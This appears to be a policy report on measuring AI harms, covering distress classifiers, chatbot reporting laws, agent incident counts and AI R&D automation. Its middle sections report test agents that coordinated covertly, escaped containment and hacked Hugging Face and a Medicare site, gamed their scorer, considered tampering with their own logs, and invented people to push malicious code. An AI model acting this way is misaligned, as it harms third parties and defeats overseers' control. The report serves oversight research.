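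### Same users, different figures

Two companies with identical users and the same definition could report very different rates. In an invented example, each has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) show real signs of suicidal planning. Both companies' classifiers catch 90% of these people, but company A's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, while company B's wrongly flags 0.5%.

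**Reported rate** = (true rate × share of real cases caught) + (share of users who are not real cases × share of them wrongly flagged)

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with real signs | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 999 | 4,993 |
| Total flagged | 2,349 | 6,343 |
| Reported rate | 0.235% | 0.634% |
| Share of flagged users who are real cases | 57% | 21% |

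Company B reports 2.7 times as much distress as company A. Company B's classifier wrongly flags only 0.5% of the users who show no real signs of distress, but there are so many of these users that the false positives outnumber the real cases. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease.

Classifiers can also make the rate look too low. If the true rate were 0.15%, a classifier that caught half the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.01% of other users would give a rate of 0.085%.

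Clinicians could correct for most of the false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. If they reviewed 1,000 of company B's flagged users and confirmed 213, the company could estimate that about 1,350 of its 6,343 flagged users were real cases. The 150 people the classifier missed are much harder to find because they are among almost 994,000 unflagged users. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of those users at random would expect to find one or two. A company can instead test its classifier on conversations that clinicians have labelled, but real users may be less explicit than the people in those conversations.

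### Distress that users bring and distress that chatbots cause

Even a classifier that identified suicidal users perfectly would count people who were suicidal before they used the chatbot. According to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year. A chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people would have many suicidal users even if it never harmed anybody.

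Talking to a chatbot may worsen a user's mental health, improve it or have no effect, and the chat log often can't show which. The Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations. As Digital Trends cautions, these associations alone do not establish that the chatbot caused the events.

A randomised trial can separate the two kinds of distress because it assigns chatbots at random, so the groups start out similar on average. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave 106 adults with mental health symptoms access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put another 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of about 6 points with Therabot and about 3 without it. Without the waiting group, the researchers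 would have credited the chatbot with nearly twice the improvement it caused. The trial shows that a chatbot can help, but the researchers supervised this one closely, so the result may not apply to general-purpose products.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have been better off without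 one.

Neither trial was large or long enough to study suicide, which kills roughly 14 in 100,000 Americans a year. That would take a cohort study, in which researchers record the mental health of a very large number of people before they start using a chatbot, then follow them for years through their medical records. Heavy and light users might still differ in ways the records don't capture.

When developers release a new model or safeguard, they can run a stronger test by giving it to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with the users still waiting. For example, OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped anyway, and finding out how many requires a comparison with a similar group that got no reminders.

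Neither the Therabot trial nor the ChatGPT one provides a way to turn OpenAI's 0.15% into a number of people whom ChatGPT harmed.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California has nevertheless made reporting one mental health figure compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

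ChatGPT may well qualify, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do. But a bill analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with Replika and Character.ai, whose makers market them as companions. OpenAI could cite this contrast if it wanted to avoid reporting.

Under SB 243, an operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, it must also report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts and give the number of referrals in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators to keep logs that let them count referrals accurately, which may mean changing their contracts with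 chatbot suppliers.

The referral count measures how often a chatbot displayed a hotline notice. It doesn't show how many people saw one, whether they called the hotline or what happened to them. Suppose two platforms each have 1,500 suicidal users in a year. The first detects 90% of them and refers each one in four separate conversations, which makes 5,400 referrals. The second detects 30% and refers each one once, which makes 450. The first platform reports 12 times as many referrals because it detects three times as many suicidal users and refers each one four times as often.

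A high referral count could also come from a large platform, unusually vulnerable users or false alarms. Readers will struggle to tell these apart because the report can include only the items listed in the law, which don't include the number of users. The law doesn't specify whether to count referrals outside California. It requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" but doesn't name any, so two companies could comply using very different classifiers.

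A low count of referrals can also mean that a chatbot failed to make them. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than a dozen accounts and found that the chatbot did not reliably suggest a hotline or professional help, The Korea Times reports. OpenAI says the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. If Common Sense Media is right, each missed referral would lower the company's count and make its figure look better.

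An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful information. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required operators to submit to regular outside audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure would have described the product's own behaviour, which is much closer to harm that the developer causes.

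According to ArcaMax, critics said that industry had watered the bill down, and several groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support. A press release from the California State Senate had said the reports would help give a fuller picture of how chatbots affect users' mental health, but a count of referrals alone shows little about those effects.

California passed a second chatbot law in September 2026, but it doesn't change how referrals are counted. The law, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires operators that admit children to assess a new chatbot's risks to them before releasing it. Independent auditors will check compliance, generally by January 2029 and every two years after that, but they won't have to check the number of referrals.

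### New York's chatbot laws

New York requires an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service, but it doesn't require companies to count what they detect (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, 2025). The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The law firm Davis Polk points out that the law doesn't define "expression." If the state later asked for a count, one company might include a bleak joke and another might not.

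A second law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that the law covers much more than apps marketed as companions. For users under 18, it bans features such as flattery, claims to have human emotions and encouragement of self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It doesn't require periodic reports either.

One clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This protects children from products that exploit information about their feelings, but it may also stop the chatbot from detecting that a child has been getting worse for weeks. The clause probably still allows a company to compile anonymous statistics, because it restricts the chatbot's features and not the company's research.

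### The privacy objection

Many people would object to a company searching their conversations for signs of mental illness and reporting the result to the government. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots appeal to people partly because they are always available and don't judge. Users who thought somebody was counting their suicidal thoughts might stop mentioning them. They would lose a source of comfort, and the reported rate would fall even though their mental health hadn't improved.

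This objection is fairly weak against a published total. California and New York already require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, so adding up the results intrudes no further on users. SB 243 also bans identifiers and personal information from the reports, and a regulator could withhold very small counts, as developers already do in their usage statistics.

Regular totals might reduce the demand for more intrusive evidence. Lawsuits can expose far more about individual users than an annual figure would. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its users. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that eight states sued the company that October.

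Checking a classifier is more intrusive because clinicians have to read real conversations. Under SB 1119, an operator can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict what they copy or write down. Applying the same rules to clinicians could limit the intrusion. Asking users for permission would protect them better but make the sample less representative. The privacy objection is strongest against linking individual chat logs to medical records, which researchers should do only with users' consent.

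### Counting bad responses

The share of users in distress does poorly as an indicator of harm on two of the five questions. It measures signs of distress in what users write rather than harm, and nobody can yet tell how much of that distress the chatbot caused. It does better on units, because distressed users per million weekly users is easy to understand, as long as every company uses the same period. An annual rate would be much higher than a weekly one, because far more people have a crisis at some point in a year than in any given week.

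A developer may have the data only for its own apps, and outsiders can check the figure only if they have access to the conversations and the classifier.

As a better indicator, developers could report the share of conversations with signs of suicidal intent in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to direct the user to help. This still wouldn't prove that a response hurt anyone, but attribution is easier because the developer's own product generated the response.

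OpenAI must already have something like this figure, because it announced a 65% reduction in how often responses fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave only the reduction, which could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

Experts do not always agree on which responses are bad. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. A regulator would therefore have to write the standard itself, with examples, and limit it to the clearest failures. It should also test every developer's classifier on the same set of conversations, as with work tasks, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real users' conversations.

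Developers should report the number of users in distress alongside the failure rate, because a 1% failure rate affects far more people on a platform with a million suicidal users than on one with a thousand.

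## Misuse and unauthorised actions by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents under test broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to access. People also misuse AI for crimes such as fraud and hacking. Both kinds of harm happen as events that a company ought to be able to count, but the total depends on what the company counts. The best-documented case could be reported as one incident, 700 or 17,600.

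### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The test's designers did not intend these tasks to be impossible, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of them are. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone.

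Some of the agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for a way to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service meant for downloading software, and they used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its servers, took login credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

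OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

### What counts as one event

| Unit | Number |
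|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 |
| Outside parties whose systems or accounts the agents used | At least 3 |
| Hugging Face server processes on which agents ran commands | 41 |
| Agents in the attack | About 700 |
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 |
| Attackers' actions that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 |
| Messages and files on the board | More than 70,000 |
| Raw entries that made up those messages and files | About 1.2 million |

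The number of actions comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would be another unit of measurement.

A count of agents depends on how the developer divides work among them. One agent that runs for a week might do as much damage as 50 that run for a few hours each. A count of actions depends on which logs survive. Counting incidents avoids both problems, but it gives an attack by 700 agents the same weight as a mistake by one agent.

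It also leaves the company to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI treats the activity against its own infrastructure as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Someone else could reasonably count it all as one incident, because the agents exploited the same internal service throughout.

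A better main unit would be each outside person or organisation whose system an agent entered or changed without permission. The Hugging Face attack would then count as at least three victims: Hugging Face itself, a user of an unnamed storage service, and a customer of the cloud company Modal. Victims are harder to merge than incidents, and each victim can confirm or dispute the report. The developer should give the number of agents as a measure of the incident's size, and count break-ins to its own systems separately.

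### What the reports added to one another

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, an intrusion into its systems by autonomous agents. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model had powered the agents. It thought the attacker might have removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

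OpenAI's technical report supplied facts that the victim could not have known, including which models took part, which other outside parties were affected and what had gone wrong inside OpenAI since the spring. Wijk and colleagues revised the explanation of the attack after reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. The transcripts suggest that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. They assumed it would check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

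The investigators also showed how an outsider can test whether a company has handed over enough evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they described the limits of this sample, it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could test a company's incident count in a similar way, by taking a random sample of raw logs and checking whether the count includes the unauthorised actions found there.

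Some of the results still depended on definitions. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions under a narrow definition, and about 50% did under looser ones. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions. A legal right of access would reduce this concern because investigators would depend less on invitations.

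Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent a repeat. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A regulator could therefore ask for the basic count within days and the cause later.

### When the clock starts

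A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

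Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date of the intrusion. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the delay was 83 days if both dates are Australian. One day hardly matters here, but a rule with a 72-hour deadline should specify a time zone or count in hours.

The table applies New York's and California's usual reporting deadlines to the intrusion. Neither state's law would have covered it, because nobody was hurt, but the table shows how much a report's due date depends on when the deadline starts to run.

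| Start of the clock | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | How late the email was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, 18 June | 21 June | 3 July | 81 or 69 days |
| Discovery, 12 August at the latest | 15 August | 27 August | 26 or 14 days |
| End of the company's investigation, if that was 10 September | 13 September | 25 September | Not late |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. New York's reporting deadline would apply even if a company had not finished its investigation.

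A deadline that runs from the event would punish some companies for not reporting intrusions they did not know about. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer, but it does not count the time before discovery. The best solution is to keep New York's starting point, a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, and to make the company report the dates of the event, the discovery and the notice. The regulator could then publish how long each company typically takes to find incidents and to report them. In the Medicare case, discovery took up to 55 days and reporting took at least 29 more.

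The choice of date also affects periodic totals. The intrusion happened in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI discovered it in the third, so a second-quarter report filed in July would have left it out. The AI Incident Database files the case under 18 June, the date of the event. Using the event date is right for measuring a trend, provided that companies correct their earlier totals when they find old incidents. Otherwise, a thorough search of past records would inflate the total for the quarter of the search and leave earlier totals too low.

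Reporting deadlines are of little use if nobody reads the notice. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips that Services Australia checked once a day, and staff saw the email about a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia has also been slow to report its own failures. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

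### Who finds out first

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion itself, but only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. Hugging Face's automated security system flagged the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after that attack ended, OpenAI began to connect it with OpenAI's own tests while investigating an alert about its own network.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that targeted real people and organisations during a hacking test. The activity started on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no system for watching the agents' behaviour as the test ran. Anthropic was much slower to notice its test model's false tip to Philadelphia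 police.

These cases suggest that developers should report who first noticed each incident. If outsiders discover most of a developer's incidents, its own monitoring is probably poor, and the true number of incidents is likely higher than the number it reports.

### Near misses

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and it missed some and failed to act on others, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

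- **8 May:** An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the internal software service, and failed.
- **26 May:** Agents succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents gave themselves administrator access to the service.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
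- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity put the service out of action. OpenAI found the break-in, took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The failed attempt in May was a near miss. The later events would probably count as full "control incidents" under the definition that NIST and other American agencies published in October, because agents had got past their operator's limits. OpenAI could therefore have had at least two incidents to report for the second quarter. A quarterly total would still have come too late, since the quarter ended only 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Near misses are most useful when they are reported individually and promptly, so that someone outside the company can ask why the test is still running.

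The number of near misses has the same weakness as the crash counts when reported periodically, because it rises when monitoring improves. OpenAI is expanding a system that reads agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It claims the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack, though Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim. If the system works, OpenAI will record many more near misses next year even if its agents behave better.

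Asking what share of agent activity a company monitors could help a regulator interpret a rise in reported near misses. If reports doubled while that share rose from 40% to 80%, wider monitoring could explain the whole increase. If the share had stayed at 40%, the increase would be more worrying. The share would not show how many near misses go undetected in the monitored activity, so the regulator would also need to test the monitoring, for example by having the company run agents with planted misbehaviour.

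### Ranking incidents by severity

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare intrusion "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, said its impact was "relatively minor". They can both be right, because Albanese was talking about an agent that ignored repeated refusals and Marles about the damage. A severity scale therefore has to rate an agent's conduct separately from the damage it causes.

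In August, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency commented on a report of a much smaller case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change (ASD, 2026). Breaking into a government website sounds far worse, but OpenAI found no sign that any Medicare patient lost anything, while the gym customer lost a place on the waiting list.

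| Event | Known harm | Plausible worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | A customer lost a place on a waiting list | Little more |
| Medicare portal | Exposure of non-public files; cost of investigating | Damage to the statistics service |
| AISI's hacking test | None found | Malicious code in publicly used software |
| Hugging Face | Theft of private data and credentials; cost of rebuilding servers | Tampering with models that many others download |

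A company should score each incident twice, once for the harm done and once for the harm narrowly avoided. Without the second score, AISI's case would rank below the gym booking. A volunteer or employee who maintained the software had to spot the malicious code and reject it, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

OpenAI is developing severity levels to decide when staff must respond. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised cooperation between agents and breaches of other organisations' security. These are sensible for an internal alarm, but they classify what the agent did rather than how it affected others. The American agencies' October practices contain no common scale, so a regulator would have to write one.

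It should then publish the number of incidents at each level rather than combine them into a single score. If a minor incident scored 1 and a severe one scored 5, five gym bookings would count as much as one Hugging Face attack, which makes little sense.

The way companies publish individual cases can also distort how severe the harms appear. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, together with six reports. Tom's Hardware noted that the Medicare case did not seem to be among them. For security reasons, cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", so the most serious ones may be published last. A periodic total should include these cases from the start, even if the company has to withhold the details.

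### Banned accounts and blocked requests

Reports on misuse, where a person directs the harm, typically give the number of accounts the developer banned and a few case studies of what criminals or hostile governments tried to do. The case studies help other companies recognise new methods. But the developer chooses which cases to publish, so an increase from five one year to ten the next would not show that misuse had doubled.

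The number of bans, like the number of accounts closed for fraud, depends on detection as well as on misuse. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts in the spring and 15,000 in the autumn, all of them correctly. Misuse may have grown from 20,000 accounts to 30,000 while the company continued to catch half, in which case the number it missed rose from 10,000 to 15,000. Or misuse may have stayed at 20,000 accounts while the company improved from catching half to catching three-quarters, in which case the number it missed fell from 10,000 to 5,000.

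The company could help distinguish these cases by running its spring detection system on its autumn data. If the old system flagged 15,000 accounts, misuse had probably grown. If it flagged only 10,000, better detection would be the more likely explanation. However, criminals learn to avoid old detection systems, which would make growth in misuse look like better detection.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people were involved or how much harm they did. A scammer who opens 20 accounts adds 20 to the total. An account that the company closes after one message counts the same as one used for fraud for three months. Reporting the typical time between the first sign of misuse and the ban would help, because it indicates how long the harm could continue.

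Developers' statistics on blocked requests are also hard to interpret, because they may include a victim's attempts to analyse an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to a freely downloadable model.

Hugging Face's initial uncertainty about its attacker also shows that a victim may be unable to tell misuse from an agent acting on its own. Only someone with the developer's logs can see what instructions the agent received. A company should be able to report an event as "cause unknown" and reclassify it later, to avoid delaying the report or counting the event twice.

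### AISI's 122 test runs

Tests avoid some of these problems because the tester knows how many times each agent ran and can read everything it did. AISI ran its hacking test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval.

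The table gives the results for each model. The figure of nine runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 follows from AISI's statement that both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **19** |

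Finding no misbehaviour in the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of behaving well in all nine.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained activity. Treating them as 19 independent events would make the estimated rate seem far more certain than it is.

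We can also infer very little about ordinary use from the 8%, because the test conditions would not arise when someone asks an agent to compare train fares, for example. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. As Pinsent Masons points out, nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the task.

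Applying the rate to OpenAI's review would imply about 82 million runs with unsanctioned actions per billion, and nothing published so far suggests a figure near that. But even a very low rate could matter, since one incident per million runs would mean a thousand incidents in a billion runs.

Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful new models. This seems unlikely for AISI, which has no models to sell and had to admit weaknesses in its own monitoring. Tests like AISI's are useful for comparing models under the same harsh conditions, but they cannot replace a count of incidents outside the laboratory.

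### Runs, hours or actions

To turn real incidents into a rate, a company needs to measure how much its agents worked. It could count runs or agent-hours (one agent working for one hour). The two measures can rank companies in opposite orders, as an example with two invented companies shows.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average length of a run | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
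| Agent-hours | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents | 2 | 2 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 0.2 | 2 |
| Incidents per 1,000 agent-hours | 2 | 0.2 |

Counting incidents per run makes company B look ten times as dangerous as company A, but counting them per agent-hour makes it look a tenth as dangerous. Agent-hours are fairer because a long run gives an agent more opportunities to do something wrong, but they depend on hardware speed. If faster chips let company A's agents do the same work in half the time, its incident rate per agent-hour would double without any change in their behaviour.

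Counting the actions that agents take with tools, such as opening a web page or running a command, would avoid this problem. Developers can do this from their logs, but a regulator would have to define one action so that companies did not split or combine them differently. Until it does, companies should report both runs and agent-hours.

They should also separate internal testing and training from customer use. OpenAI's two cases and AISI's all happened inside organisations that were developing or testing models, where the agents had fewer safeguards than customers' agents have. Suppose a company has five incidents in a million internal runs and none in 999 million customer runs. Its overall rate would be 0.005 per million runs, a thousand times lower than its internal rate.

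## Harms without an accepted measure

A developer can count break-ins by its agents and the accounts it bans, although the totals need careful interpretation. Nobody has yet found anything as good to count for some of the harms that worry governments most.

An indicator can fail because people don't agree on what the harm is, as with concentration of power. It can fail because the proxy changes for reasons unrelated to the harm. For example, in June 2026 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. An indicator can also fail because the data don't exist. People who try to make biological weapons don't report it, so researchers had to run a laboratory trial to find out whether chatbots help, and only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks.

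### Anthropic's automation index

Governments worry that using AI to do AI research could improve models faster than people learn to test and control them, though the practice harms nobody directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At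 level 5 it would find a problem, choose a solution, and build, test and deploy it with no human involved.

Anthropic's own models used internal records such as Slack messages to rate the company's work. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company still believes other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation.

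An index like this could rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. A newer model might give the same records higher ratings than an older one did. As with the work-task classifiers, re-rating an old sample would reveal this. The index could also rise because of how tasks are weighted. Suppose a company counts all tasks equally, and AI leads 26 out of 100 in one week. The next week, AI also leads 50 small checks that nobody would have bothered with before. Its share rises to 76 out of 150, or 51%, although the staff are doing the same work. Weighting tasks by the hours a person would need for them would make small checks count for little.

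The choice of level can also affect what a government concludes from the figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, suggests that planners should revise their assumptions if AI "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway to that threshold if AI has to lead the work, but has already passed it if collaboration is enough.

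### Doing more of the work and going faster

The share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how fast the research goes. If the tasks followed one after another, with nothing else holding them up, the overall effect would be:

**Speed-up** = 1 ÷ the sum, over all kinds of work, of (share of the work ÷ how many times faster AI makes it)

Suppose AI leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and does nothing on the other 10%, measured by the time people would need without AI. Suppose also that AI makes the work it leads ten times faster.

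| Effect of AI on collaborative work | Calculation | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 ÷ (0.026 + 0.64 + 0.10) | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1 ÷ (0.026 + 0.427 + 0.10) | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 1 ÷ (0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10) | 2.2 times |

A company with an index of 26% could therefore be working a third faster than before or more than twice as fast. Real research is also delayed when experiments have to wait for computing power, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

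Anthropic looked at speed separately and found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with its Opus 5.5 model in September. It put the speed-up at 1.7 times in the document for Haiku 5.5.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its own estimate after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth in the previous 19 months. The table gives the results reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

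| Models and method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the change, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

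An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not show whether a company has passed a threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku document partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A rule that covered only public models would detect an acceleration late.

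Asking staff is easier, but their answers are less reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had found similar faults in an earlier Anthropic survey, including its sample size and how it framed the questions.

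Even a perfect survey would not settle how to convert the answers into a pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast. It is unclear whether both estimates refer to the same kind of gain. If they do, the reported fourfold gain is about a tenth of what Anthropic thinks is needed, but close to Redwood's estimate.

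The share of code that AI writes is easier to count, but it probably overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research argues that if AI writes 90% of a company's code, its engineers might still be less than twice as productive as they were without AI, because people use AI to produce a lot of code that wasn't worth writing by hand.

### Reporting on models that only the developer uses

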